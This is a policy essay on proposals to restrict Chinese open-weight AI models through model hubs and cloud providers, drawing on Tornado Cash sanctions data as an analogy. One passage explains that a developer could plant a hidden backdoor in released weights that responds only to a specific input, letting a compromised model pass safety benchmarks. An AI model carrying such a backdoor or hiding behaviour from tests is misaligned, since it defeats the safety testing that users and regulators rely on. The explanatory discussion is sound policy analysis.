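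Scam centres are an easier case, because both governments already treat scamming as a crime. For a banned model, they would first have to agree on what counts as failing a test, and each would then have to act against its own leading companies. MacCarthy thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model, foreign or domestic, had to meet American safety requirements to enter the American market. This might have some effect even on a company that gives its weights away. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has reportedly tripled since K3's release. Losing a large market could therefore hurt the company.

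MacCarthy had earlier expected less from the talks. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised the two governments to exchange technical practices without negotiating and to leave open-source policy out of the discussion. That month MacCarthy also wrote, in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, that the talks could begin with no expectation of an agreement. By August he was describing them as a good place to start on controlling dangerous models. The positions are compatible if information sharing comes first and joint controls come later, but the offshore gap would stay open until the controls are in place.

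The talks have so far followed the modest version. In September the two countries agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Ahead of a November summit in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they would use a new dialogue to share testing methods and open a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. MacCarthy's plan would first require common testing methods, and removing a model that failed would take a further agreement.

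China may have its own reasons to go further. In July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, highlighted a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release. The Wire China's *The AI issue America and China can cooperate on now* (2026) presents open-weight models as a practical starting point for cooperation, because the two countries share interests and could verify compliance technically. It also warns that, because they trust each other so little, either might be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

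That warning is relevant to how Washington would write its rule. Beijing could conceivably help enforce a ban on models that fail an agreed test, but it has no reason to help enforce one that covers models because they are Chinese.

### Country of origin or test result

Hubs and clouds could enforce rules based on test results or on origin, which makes the two easy to confuse. A rule based on test results depends on what a model can do, whether it comes from Meta or Moonshot, while one based on origin depends on which government has power over the developer.

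Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* argues that every capable model should have to pass an assessment for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before it enters the American market, and that officials should be able to withdraw it if later testing finds a flaw. The article notes that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass its internet regulator's content screening before they offer a model to the public. It argues that calling Chinese open models too risky and American ones acceptable uses safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism".

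That charge leaves out some reasons to care about a model's origin that have little to do with its test performance. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by a former State Department official, cites the American ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Commerce Department reasoned that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, so the software was an unacceptable risk however well it worked. The same reasoning would let the department restrict the AI company Moonshot because of its ties to the Chinese state. The parallel is imperfect, since Kaspersky's program had privileged access to its users' computers and received updates from the company, while downloaded model weights can run on an isolated American machine.

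A developer could, however, plant a hidden weakness in the weights before release. According to War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, such a weakness may respond only to a very specific input, so a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks. Testing alone therefore cannot rule out sabotage by a foreign state. The magazine also reports that in 2025 the security company Protect AI found over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. This is a reason to check the models on hubs, whoever made them, but it is not evidence that Chinese developers plant weaknesses.

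Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, worries about dependence on Chinese AI. American officials feared that the Chinese company Huawei had built espionage backdoors into its telecoms equipment, but she notes that nobody has publicly confirmed one. China's power came from customers having to return to it as their supplier. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. A Chinese model could pass every safety test and still create that kind of dependence through the software, chips and training around it. Sharma thinks the Huawei precedent supports limiting what the US government buys and inspecting both open and closed models in the United States, but she does not conclude that Washington should ban the weights.

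An origin rule does little to prevent a pandemic, since an equally capable American or French model would remain available, and a test for biological risk does little to reduce Beijing's leverage. The argument about leaks also supports the origin rule better than the test. Dependence and hidden weaknesses mostly harm the companies that use the model, so each company that stops using it is safer, whatever happens to the remaining copies. But a few people who keep the model can still cause the harms that a safety test is meant to prevent.

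*Test, Standardize, Restrict* tries to combine the two. It argues that a rushed ban would fail, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. Under its proposal, the government would test models, publish the results, and develop standards that clouds, coding platforms and business software vendors would at first adopt voluntarily. Federal purchasing rules could then make the standards binding on contractors, as happened with an earlier standard for protecting sensitive information. The Commerce Department could also use the test results to decide which Chinese models to restrict, and for which uses. The article cites as precedent the 2025 rule on connected vehicles, which covered a defined category of technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

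Basing restrictions on published tests would make them easier to defend, but the proposed tests are not neutral about a model's origin. They would measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as resistance to hijacking and the presence of backdoors. A model that repeats Beijing's account of the Tiananmen massacre would fail on that point even if it were otherwise secure. Buyers may reasonably want to know this, but it is a weak ground for calling a model dangerous, and testing for it would make Chinese cooperation on a common test much harder to get.

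### Tiered release, screened downloads and careful hubs

Other proposals use intermediaries without banning anything. In June CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish risk assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of release and set best practices for how clouds test the security of models from untrusted developers when deploying them. Clouds do not always do such testing. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves the evaluation to the customer.

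Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of openness based on how safe a model has been shown to be. Most models would stay open to everyone, and existing ones would not necessarily have to be withdrawn. If a new model exceeded a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Özcan and colleagues base this on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which vet researchers and hold them to security rules. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

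Proponents want common standards because companies now judge similar models differently. In 2025 Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so they do not prove that R1 was as dangerous, but the comparison shows that one developer's caution offers little protection when another can publish a comparably capable model.

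Tiered release avoids the problem of recalling copies because it restricts access before the public has any. It needs a developer willing to hold the weights back, or a government able to make it do so. A hub can check credentials for the developer, but it cannot screen downloads of a model already available elsewhere. If one approved researcher leaked the files, the arrangement would also end for that model, so the vetting must be much stricter than a login page. Licence terms are a weak substitute, as Özcan and colleagues observe, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models despite terms forbidding it.

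Gorwa and Veale argue that model hubs could do more, provided they act as a "careful, fair, and proportionate" point of regulation. They consider this harder than removing illegal posts because a model can contain content, in that it may reproduce material from its training data, and is also a tool whose uses its host cannot foresee. A model trained on hateful text could help researchers build a hate speech detector or help someone flood a forum with hate speech. Hubs have responded with restricted access, special licences and added safety features, but Gorwa and Veale consider many of these features flawed and think relying on licences may be unsustainable. They wrote in 2023, when hubs had little legal guidance. Their approach suits judgements about particular models, such as GPT-4chan, better than a general order to remove everything from one country.

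### Limits on powerful models without a ban

Some people who want firm limits on the most powerful models reject a ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, that his company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and never publish it, so that danger does not depend on whether American companies use Chinese open weights.

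He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He accepts that open weights may carry a higher risk, because developers can hardly monitor their use and cannot withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei's objection is strong against a rule on business users but weaker against MacCarthy's rule, which would make hubs and clouds refuse everyone, including would-be attackers. Amodei also wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so the two disagree less than the word "ban" suggests. Even earlier, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. These measures would slow the development of new models but would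 not affect copies of existing ones.

Anthropic sells closed models, and critics including David Sacks have accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. His alternatives would also burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors. *Regulate, Don't Ban* treats his distillation policy as an indirect way to eliminate those competitors. Amodei does not propose this in his statement, but he also does not specify what the "policy interventions" against distillation would be.

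Amodei disputes the claim in the industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) that openness improves safety. He argues that an attacker might use a capable model to quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and treatments would take years. He wants such questions settled by testing models before release.

He adds that testing would have to be global to work and include the Chinese Communist Party, and he thinks shared fear of biological weapons might make this possible. So he and MacCarthy both need China to take part. Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen if Beijing stays out and a Chinese developer publishes a model that fails the tests. American officials would then have to leave the model available or turn to the hubs and clouds.

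## The case that such control is futile or too costly

Opponents of ordering hubs and clouds to restrict a model make two objections, often together. The first is that the order would fail because anyone who wanted the model could still get it. The second is that legitimate users such as companies, researchers and security teams would lose a cheap tool, and the market would narrow to a few sellers of closed models. One article in Just Security, for example, predicts that export controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective, while potentially disrupting innovation and American influence".

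### Why a ban might fail

The way around a ban would depend on how people use the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Someone who uses DeepSeek's website could connect through a VPN, a service that makes traffic appear to come from another country. A company that runs the model itself could download the files from a mirror or a torrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. It could then run the model offline, where regulators couldn't see it, and retrain it until its origin was hard to establish.

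A closed model is much easier to stop. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer in June, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access to them. Moonshot cannot switch off the copies of K3 that other people hold.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) compares weights with quantum computers, which the department put under export controls in 2024. Quantum computers need special refrigerators and shielding, bulky equipment that officials can trace. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, and people around the world already have them. The comparison is accurate about the files but omits the hardware needed to run them, which for K3 is a data-centre server.

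David Sacks, the outside White House adviser, said in August that restrictions on open models "would do nothing to stop Chinese labs from shipping the next Kimi", according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull. An order to American hubs would leave Moonshot, Kimi's developer, free to publish new models.

The main reply is that a restriction can be useful without stopping everyone. Tom's Hardware notes that limits on payments and app downloads still work against users of the hosted service. A company trying to run the model through a foreign subsidiary would face identity checks at cloud providers and American export law, which extends abroad. Stout himself cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China, which found that imports of the controlled goods fell in the short term, while the affected Chinese firms spent more on research and filed more patents. He concludes that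 export controls at best delay their targets. That delay could be enough for a government that only wants a few months to repair vulnerable software.

Stout also favours some control through intermediaries. He wants companies that provide access to models to look for abuse, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. His main example is a closed lab detecting customers who copy its model, but a provider that serves K3 can see the same information. Providers could then keep selling access to K3 and catch some of the people misusing it, though they would miss anyone running the files on their own machines.

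### What lawful users would lose

The argument that such control is overreach starts with the price of the models it would restrict. Tom's Hardware puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. Few customers would treat those two as substitutes, so comparing more similar models gives a better idea of the saving. Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular text leaderboard and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half while its usage rose.

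Some of the best evidence on this objection comes from the House investigation, run by committees that want less use of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American providers' machines. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families and deployed them at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

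DoorDash's answer suggests that a ban would be expensive for a few systems and a nuisance for the rest. But Congress was investigating the company, which gave it a reason to play down its dependence. Much also depends on which models it could switch to, and in the independent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Startups expect to lose more. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that cutting them off from foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes the letter in an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and adds that nearly half the founders in a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered all open-weight models, so a ban on Chinese ones would affect a smaller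 share.

Researchers would lose models whose inner workings they can examine. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, called the prospect of losing all the Chinese models a "big problem for doing research" in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Security teams also use open models for work that closed ones refuse, as Hugging Face did after its July break-in. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, while a small open model running on each device might screen for phishing or sort through logs at little cost.

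Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) extends the objection to the whole market. It warns that if a few closed providers dominate American AI, they may gain enough influence to shape the rules and keep newcomers out. It compares a ban on models with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese carmakers advanced abroad. The article gives no figures for these effects. The comparison also works only if a ban on models is about as effective as a tariff on cars, which is enforceable because customs officers can stop cars at a port, so readers who think a ban would be futile have to discount the comparison.

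Supporters of restrictions reply that cheap models have drawbacks that appear later. In the foreword to their report, the two chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee investigation quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They cite licences like K3's and Beijing's reported interest in curbing foreign access as signs that the terms are already tightening.

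Stout doubts that Chinese labs could profit from selling below cost to drive out rivals, because they would have to raise prices later and he finds it hard to see how a lab that gives its models away could do so. The committees' evidence on licences partly weakens his objection, since Moonshot can charge its largest users. But if Alibaba stopped publishing models, Airbnb could keep running the Qwen files it already has and would lose only later improvements. Because model files are easy to copy, a ban is hard to enforce, and there is also a limit to what Beijing could take away.

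The other reply is to narrow the rule. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes a testing regime that would remove only models that failed, and a company that lost one could switch to another, perhaps also Chinese. According to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. The estimates of what startups would lose mostly assume a blanket ban.

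### The industry letter of July 2026

The best-known statement against restrictions is an open letter dated 24 July 2026. The first version, published in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Y Combinator. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI signed later, while Anthropic did not sign.

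The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They want the government to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures, without restricting ordinary distillation. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect.

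The expanded list of signatories to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes most of the American intermediaries that a ban would have to cover, among them Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google, Databricks, Fireworks, Together AI and Vercel. These companies would probably obey a ban, but they have already told the government that they think one would be a mistake.

The letter appeared while officials were discussing what to do about K3, but it doesn't mention China, so a signatory could support restrictions specifically on Chinese models. Its call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" would also allow a rule against a model that had failed a test. The startups' letter from two days earlier addressed foreign models more directly.

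The wording is loose, as OpenAI's position shows. The Decoder, citing the Times, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models even though OpenAI had signed. OpenAI told the Times, which is suing it over copyright, that open and closed models both have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework.

The campaign appears to have worked, at least for a time. Officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and barring American cloud providers from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. By November it was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they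 use Chinese models, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models".

### Sacks's charge and the money on both sides

Sacks accuses the leading closed labs of wanting their open-source rivals removed. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that serve their own interests, often in the name of public safety. In August he added that limits on open models would cripple startups such as Harvey, a legal AI company that built its new model on K3, and that some closed labs would welcome that harm.

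The motive is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and free models put pressure on their prices (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). What they asked for is harder to establish. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made clear to reporters in July that he did not support one, without saying so directly (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Neither statement rules out lobbying for something short of a ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, predicted that the administration might create a vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. Sacks replied by denouncing the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty", according to the newsletter Newcomer.

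The opponents of restrictions also have money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models on their clouds. Sacks is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture firm with AI investments. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power.

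These interests are a reason to check each side's facts, but they don't settle the policy question. A ban could enrich OpenAI or hurt Nvidia's sales whether or not it prevented attacks.

### How the two objections fit together

A ban can be both futile and too costly only if it works much better on lawful users than on dangerous ones. If the files were so easy to get that a ban stopped nobody, Airbnb would keep its assistant and startups would keep their low prices. But a company with auditors and a public name would comply, while a criminal with a copy of the files would carry on.

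The claim is that restricting intermediaries cuts off a much larger share of a model's lawful users than of the people who would use it to cause serious harm, and that the lawful users have no comparable substitute at a similar price.

Because nearly all users are lawful, opponents who claim that a ban mainly stops lawful users need to compare the share of each group it stops. Suppose a model has a million lawful users and a hundred dangerous ones. If a ban stops half of each group, more than 99.9% of the people it stops are lawful, even though it is equally effective against both groups. To support their claim, opponents would need to show that the ban stops something like 80% of the lawful users and 10% of the dangerous ones.

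The claim would fail if most would-be attackers needed the same hubs and clouds as everyone else, as Mark MacCarthy argues. It would also fail if lawful users could easily switch to another model, or if many of them secretly kept the banned one, in which case the ban might be futile but nearly harmless.

Even if true, the claim counts only against restrictions meant to stop attackers. The House committees want American companies to stop depending on Chinese models, so a rule that changed the behaviour of law-abiding firms would serve their purpose, though they would still have to justify its cost.

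The two sides disagree on six points:

- **The effect on use.** Supporters expect most companies to drop a model once their usual supplier stops offering it, while opponents expect many to find another supplier.
- **The suppression of copies.** Supporters think hubs can keep a removed model out of easy reach. Opponents expect mirrors and renamed derivatives to replace it.
- **Dependence on clouds.** A ban has much more force if users of the most dangerous models have to rent machines than if they can run those models at home.
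- **Over-compliance.** Opponents fear that intermediaries will refuse more than the law requires, to be safe, and that lawful users of other models will lose access too.
- **Legality.** American law may not let the government order a hub to remove published files, or press it to do so informally.
- **The risk that remains.** If some individuals still get the model, the value of the restriction depends on how much harm those few can do with it that they could not have done without it.

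## What sanctions and export controls did to the use of software

Researchers have closely measured how sanctions affected the use of one program, Tornado Cash, which hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The US government could not delete the program, so it put pressure on the people and companies around it. The Treasury imposed the sanctions in August 2022 and lifted them in March 2025. Because the program runs on a public ledger, anyone can count its use before, during and after the sanctions. The American export controls on encryption in the 1990s left much poorer data, but they concerned files that people could copy and run in private, as they can with model weights.

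### How a payment passes through Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain on which every payment is public. Users appear under addresses instead of names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can read that person's payment history, as Nadler and Schär (2023) explain in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*. To hide where money came from, a user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user sends the pool a cryptographic proof of knowing the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the pool pays 1 ether to a new address. Observers can see the withdrawal but can't tell which deposit it matches. This hides the user better when 1,000 deposits are waiting in the pool than when only nine are, because the withdrawal could belong to any of them.

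In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the program, so nobody can alter it or switch it off. But a payment still depends on several other parties. Most users reach the pool through a website and a wallet app. A relayer, a paid middleman, usually submits the withdrawal, because the new address has no ether to pay the network's fee. Firms called builders then choose transactions and assemble them into blocks, proposers pick the block that joins the ledger, and thousands of computers accept it. Converting the money to dollars normally requires an exchange that checks identities.

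On 8 August 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2022) sanctioned Tornado Cash, forbidding all dealings with the program by Americans or within the United States. It stated that criminals had used the program to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers. The $7 billion looks like the total of all deposits, including lawful ones. Nadler and Schär cite analytics firms' estimates that almost 30% of the money came from illicit activity.

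### How far use fell

The main study, *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), compared average weekly deposits and withdrawals in the ether pools before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. The sanctions seem to have come as a surprise, since the program's own token reached a local peak the day before and then lost about 60% of its total market value within days. Weekly transactions fell by about 72%, with average deposits dropping from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same drop over a longer period. Users deposited 71% less ether during the 957 days of sanctions than in the 966 days before.

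Brownworth and colleagues also looked at the amount of money in the pools, which determines how well the program hides its users. After a rush of withdrawals in August 2022, deposits again exceeded withdrawals, and the average balance was higher than before the sanctions in every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether. They concluded that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool. But their baseline goes back to early 2020, when the pools were nearly empty, so a higher average is weak evidence of recovery. The largest pool also held most of the money, and its average balance fell by about 4,300 ether, more than the combined gain of about 2,400 in the other three.

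*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), a University of Zurich study of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to June 2025, found a starker result. It reports that weekly transactions fell by more than 90% on all three blockchains within a month, that the number of new users fell just as far, and that neither recovered, even after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. BNB Smart Chain and Polygon depend less on American companies than Ethereum does, yet use there fell by nearly as much. The paper suggests that major wallets use the same compliance software on every chain, so one country's sanctions spread through shared tools.

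A third count helps to explain why the two studies differ. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?* (2026), by a blockchain data company, covers every Ethereum deposit up to 12 August 2026. These are some of its quarterly figures for the four ether pools:

| Quarter | Deposits | Ether in the pools at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022, the last full quarter before the sanctions | 22,498 | 213,623 |
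| October–December 2022 | 3,004 | 100,862 |
| October–December 2023 | 4,207 | 128,167 |
| January–March 2025, the Treasury lifts the sanctions | 4,398 | 146,048 |
| April–June 2025 | 9,520 | 153,816 |
| October–December 2025 | 17,488 | 316,375 |
| April–June 2026 | 13,260 | 232,024 |

Part of the difference comes from timing. According to Bitquery, deposits fell by about 90% in the first two months, then settled at roughly a quarter of their earlier rate for two and a half years. Cristodaro and colleagues emphasise the initial drop. Brownworth and colleagues compare the average over sixteen months of sanctions with an earlier period that includes the program's slow early growth.

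The rest of the difference comes from a doubtful baseline. Cristodaro and colleagues put Ethereum's average before the sanctions at more than 3,800 deposits a week. At that rate users would have made over 500,000 deposits before August 2022, but the team's own totals come to about 202,000 for the whole period up to June 2025. Those totals agree closely with Bitquery's, so the underlying data are probably sound and the error is in the weekly average. The two sources also disagree about balances. The team found that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months and kept shrinking, whereas Bitquery's figures show them down about 40% by March 2024 and growing again. The best estimate is therefore a lasting fall of 70 to 75% on Ethereum, after a deeper initial drop.

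None of these studies had a similar, unsanctioned program for comparison, as Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge. Falling cryptocurrency prices in 2022 may explain some of the lower use in later months, but they cannot plausibly explain a collapse that began in the week of the announcement.

### Which intermediaries cooperated

Users reacted most strongly to the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and cooperation weakened with each step away from users. Brownworth and colleagues counted anyone who did not help process Tornado Cash transactions as cooperating. They could not see who was American, so they could not tell whether those who continued were breaking the law.

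Bitquery found that three of the largest relayers handled their last withdrawal within days of the announcement, and seven of the ten largest never returned. Relayers take a fee and often have a name and an address, so a prosecutor can find them. The main website went offline, GitHub removed the source code, and some exchanges began to block money from the program. Cristodaro and colleagues report that several large wallets switched off access to the program or displayed warnings. Nobody has separated the effect of these obstacles from that of users' fear of breaking the law.

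The builders were slower to respond, and the share of Ethereum blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose during the first year of sanctions. Several users had sued the Treasury, and it was unclear whether the government could sanction a program. On 17 August 2023 a court ruled for the Treasury. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including these transactions. Brownworth and colleagues infer that builders had been waiting for legal certainty. This suggests that large, well-advised companies would respond less to a threat of uncertain legality than to a clear rule.

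Tornado Cash transactions still went through. For the rest of 2023, a single firm, Titan Builder, handled nearly all of those processed by large builders, though it had produced only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that year. A transaction needs only one willing builder, and an earlier study that Brownworth and colleagues cite found a typical delay of seconds. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned 15 to 23% less in users' priority fees, so Brownworth and colleagues think the builders who kept including them acted on principle. Proposers hardly changed their behaviour, and the computers that accept blocks did not refuse those containing Tornado Cash transactions.

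Liu and colleagues give a lower figure for cooperation, finding that builders who strictly enforced the sanctions produced only 19% of blocks over the full period to March 2025. Their figure counts only builders that refused every direct transaction with the program, whereas the 89% describes a change in one month, and some of those builders may have changed back. Even the strictest builders checked only for direct payments, and they processed the money like any other once it had moved to another address.

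A transaction needs only one willing builder, and customers could likewise keep buying Kimi K3 as long as one inference provider with enough machines still sold it. Refusals would reduce use mainly by convincing customers that looking for another supplier was not worth the trouble or the legal risk. Most Tornado Cash users made a similar choice, although builders kept processing Tornado Cash transactions for a year.

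Sanctions can have a different effect when the intermediaries are beyond American reach. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange whose users are mostly in Russia. Average monthly inflows then rose considerably, to $1.3 billion, according to findings by the analytics firm Chainalysis reported by Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site. Russia did not enforce the sanctions, so Garantex's users had almost no reason to leave. ModelScope's users in China would be in much the same position after an American order against K3.

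### What came back

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, after an appeals court ruled against the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery in their summary, but they found no rebound in any of the measures they analyzed. Their data end three months after the delisting, though Bitquery's data show a rebound within that period. In April 2025, the first full month without sanctions, the number of deposits rose by 69% and the number of depositing wallets by 134%. In July 2026 the program had its busiest month ever, with 11,419 deposits.

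Most of those deposits were tiny. Almost two-thirds of July's went into the smallest pool, which takes 0.1 ether at a time, and accounted for 0.6% of the money. About a third fewer people use the program than before the sanctions. The hundred largest depositors now supply 42% of the ether, up from 24%. On 5 November 2025, sixteen wallets with no history deposited much of that day's record 106,940 ether within three hours. On 23 July 2026, one hacker sent $44 million of the roughly $57 million that arrived, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

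Lifting the sanctions therefore brought back activity much faster than users. Some former users had found a replacement. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that the rival Railgun grew from 13% of transactions in Ethereum's privacy programs in 2022 to 71% in 2025. Since 2023 Railgun has checked deposits against lists of stolen and sanctioned money, so its users can show an exchange that their funds passed the check. A business that gave up K3 for a year would likewise have settled on another model by the time the government reversed its decision.

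### Who stayed

TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency for governments and banks, found in *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* that total deposits fell by about 85%, from more than $2.8 billion in February to July 2022 to $425 million in the same months of 2023. Illicit deposits fell by about 77%. Opponents of control expect a ban to drive away lawful users but not criminals, and this comparison is the best evidence on that claim because TRM Labs used the same method before and after the sanctions.

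Thieves were therefore slightly more likely to stay than lawful users. If 30% of the money was illicit before the sanctions, as Nadler and Schär's sources estimate, these falls mean lawful deposits dropped by about 88%. Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity* reports another early estimate, that stolen money, a narrower category, made up 10.5% of the total. Starting from that figure, lawful deposits fell by about 86%. TRM Labs writes that the illicit share "nearly doubled", but by its own percentages the share rose to about one and a half times its earlier level, for instance from 30% to 45%.

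Lawful deposits fell 88% and criminal deposits fell 77%, which is far from the pattern of a futile and harmful ban, where lawful users leave and criminals stay. But there are two reasons to discount the second figure. First, the months before the sanctions were exceptional for theft. In March 2022 hackers took $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, a service for moving money between blockchains, and sent hundreds of millions of it through Tornado Cash. Without thefts of that size, criminal deposits would have fallen in 2023 even if the Treasury had done nothing. Second, TRM Labs can count only the money it recognises as illicit.

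The mix of depositors also changed. Before the sanctions, about 14% of depositors had received their money from centralised exchanges, which check customers' identities. Afterwards fewer than 3% had, according to Wu and Bear, while the share funded from addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%. People who had given their names to an exchange left in much larger proportions than others, though an address with no known owner is not evidence of crime.

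In *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues (2022) found that 487 addresses still made deposits in the first eight weeks, worth $62.6 million in total. Only 75 of those addresses had used the program before, though some of the other 412 may have belonged to old users who changed address as a precaution. More than 85% of the ether that people withdrew went through at least one other address before it reached an exchange or a similar service, probably to get past the checks there.

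Tornado Cash remained popular among major thieves. Liu and colleagues examined 60 thefts during the sanctions that each cost victims more than $100,000 and whose proceeds the attacker laundered. Tornado Cash was the main laundering tool in 47 of them (78%). On each of the three days with the largest deposits under the sanctions, a single hacker supplied between 77% and 99.5% of the money. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sanctions "fail to deter malicious actors", but they give no comparable percentage for the years before, so the 78% could be a fall from a higher level. It is also a share of thefts, not of the program's money, so it cannot be compared with the 30%.

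Some of the most dangerous users did leave Tornado Cash. TRM Labs found that North Korean hackers had largely abandoned it by 2023 for mixing services that handle Bitcoin. Blockworks, again citing Chainalysis, names Sinbad as their preferred replacement, and YoMix took over after Sinbad was gone. Switching may have been difficult, since illicit addresses sent $504 million to mixers of all kinds in 2023, about half of the $1 billion they sent in 2022.

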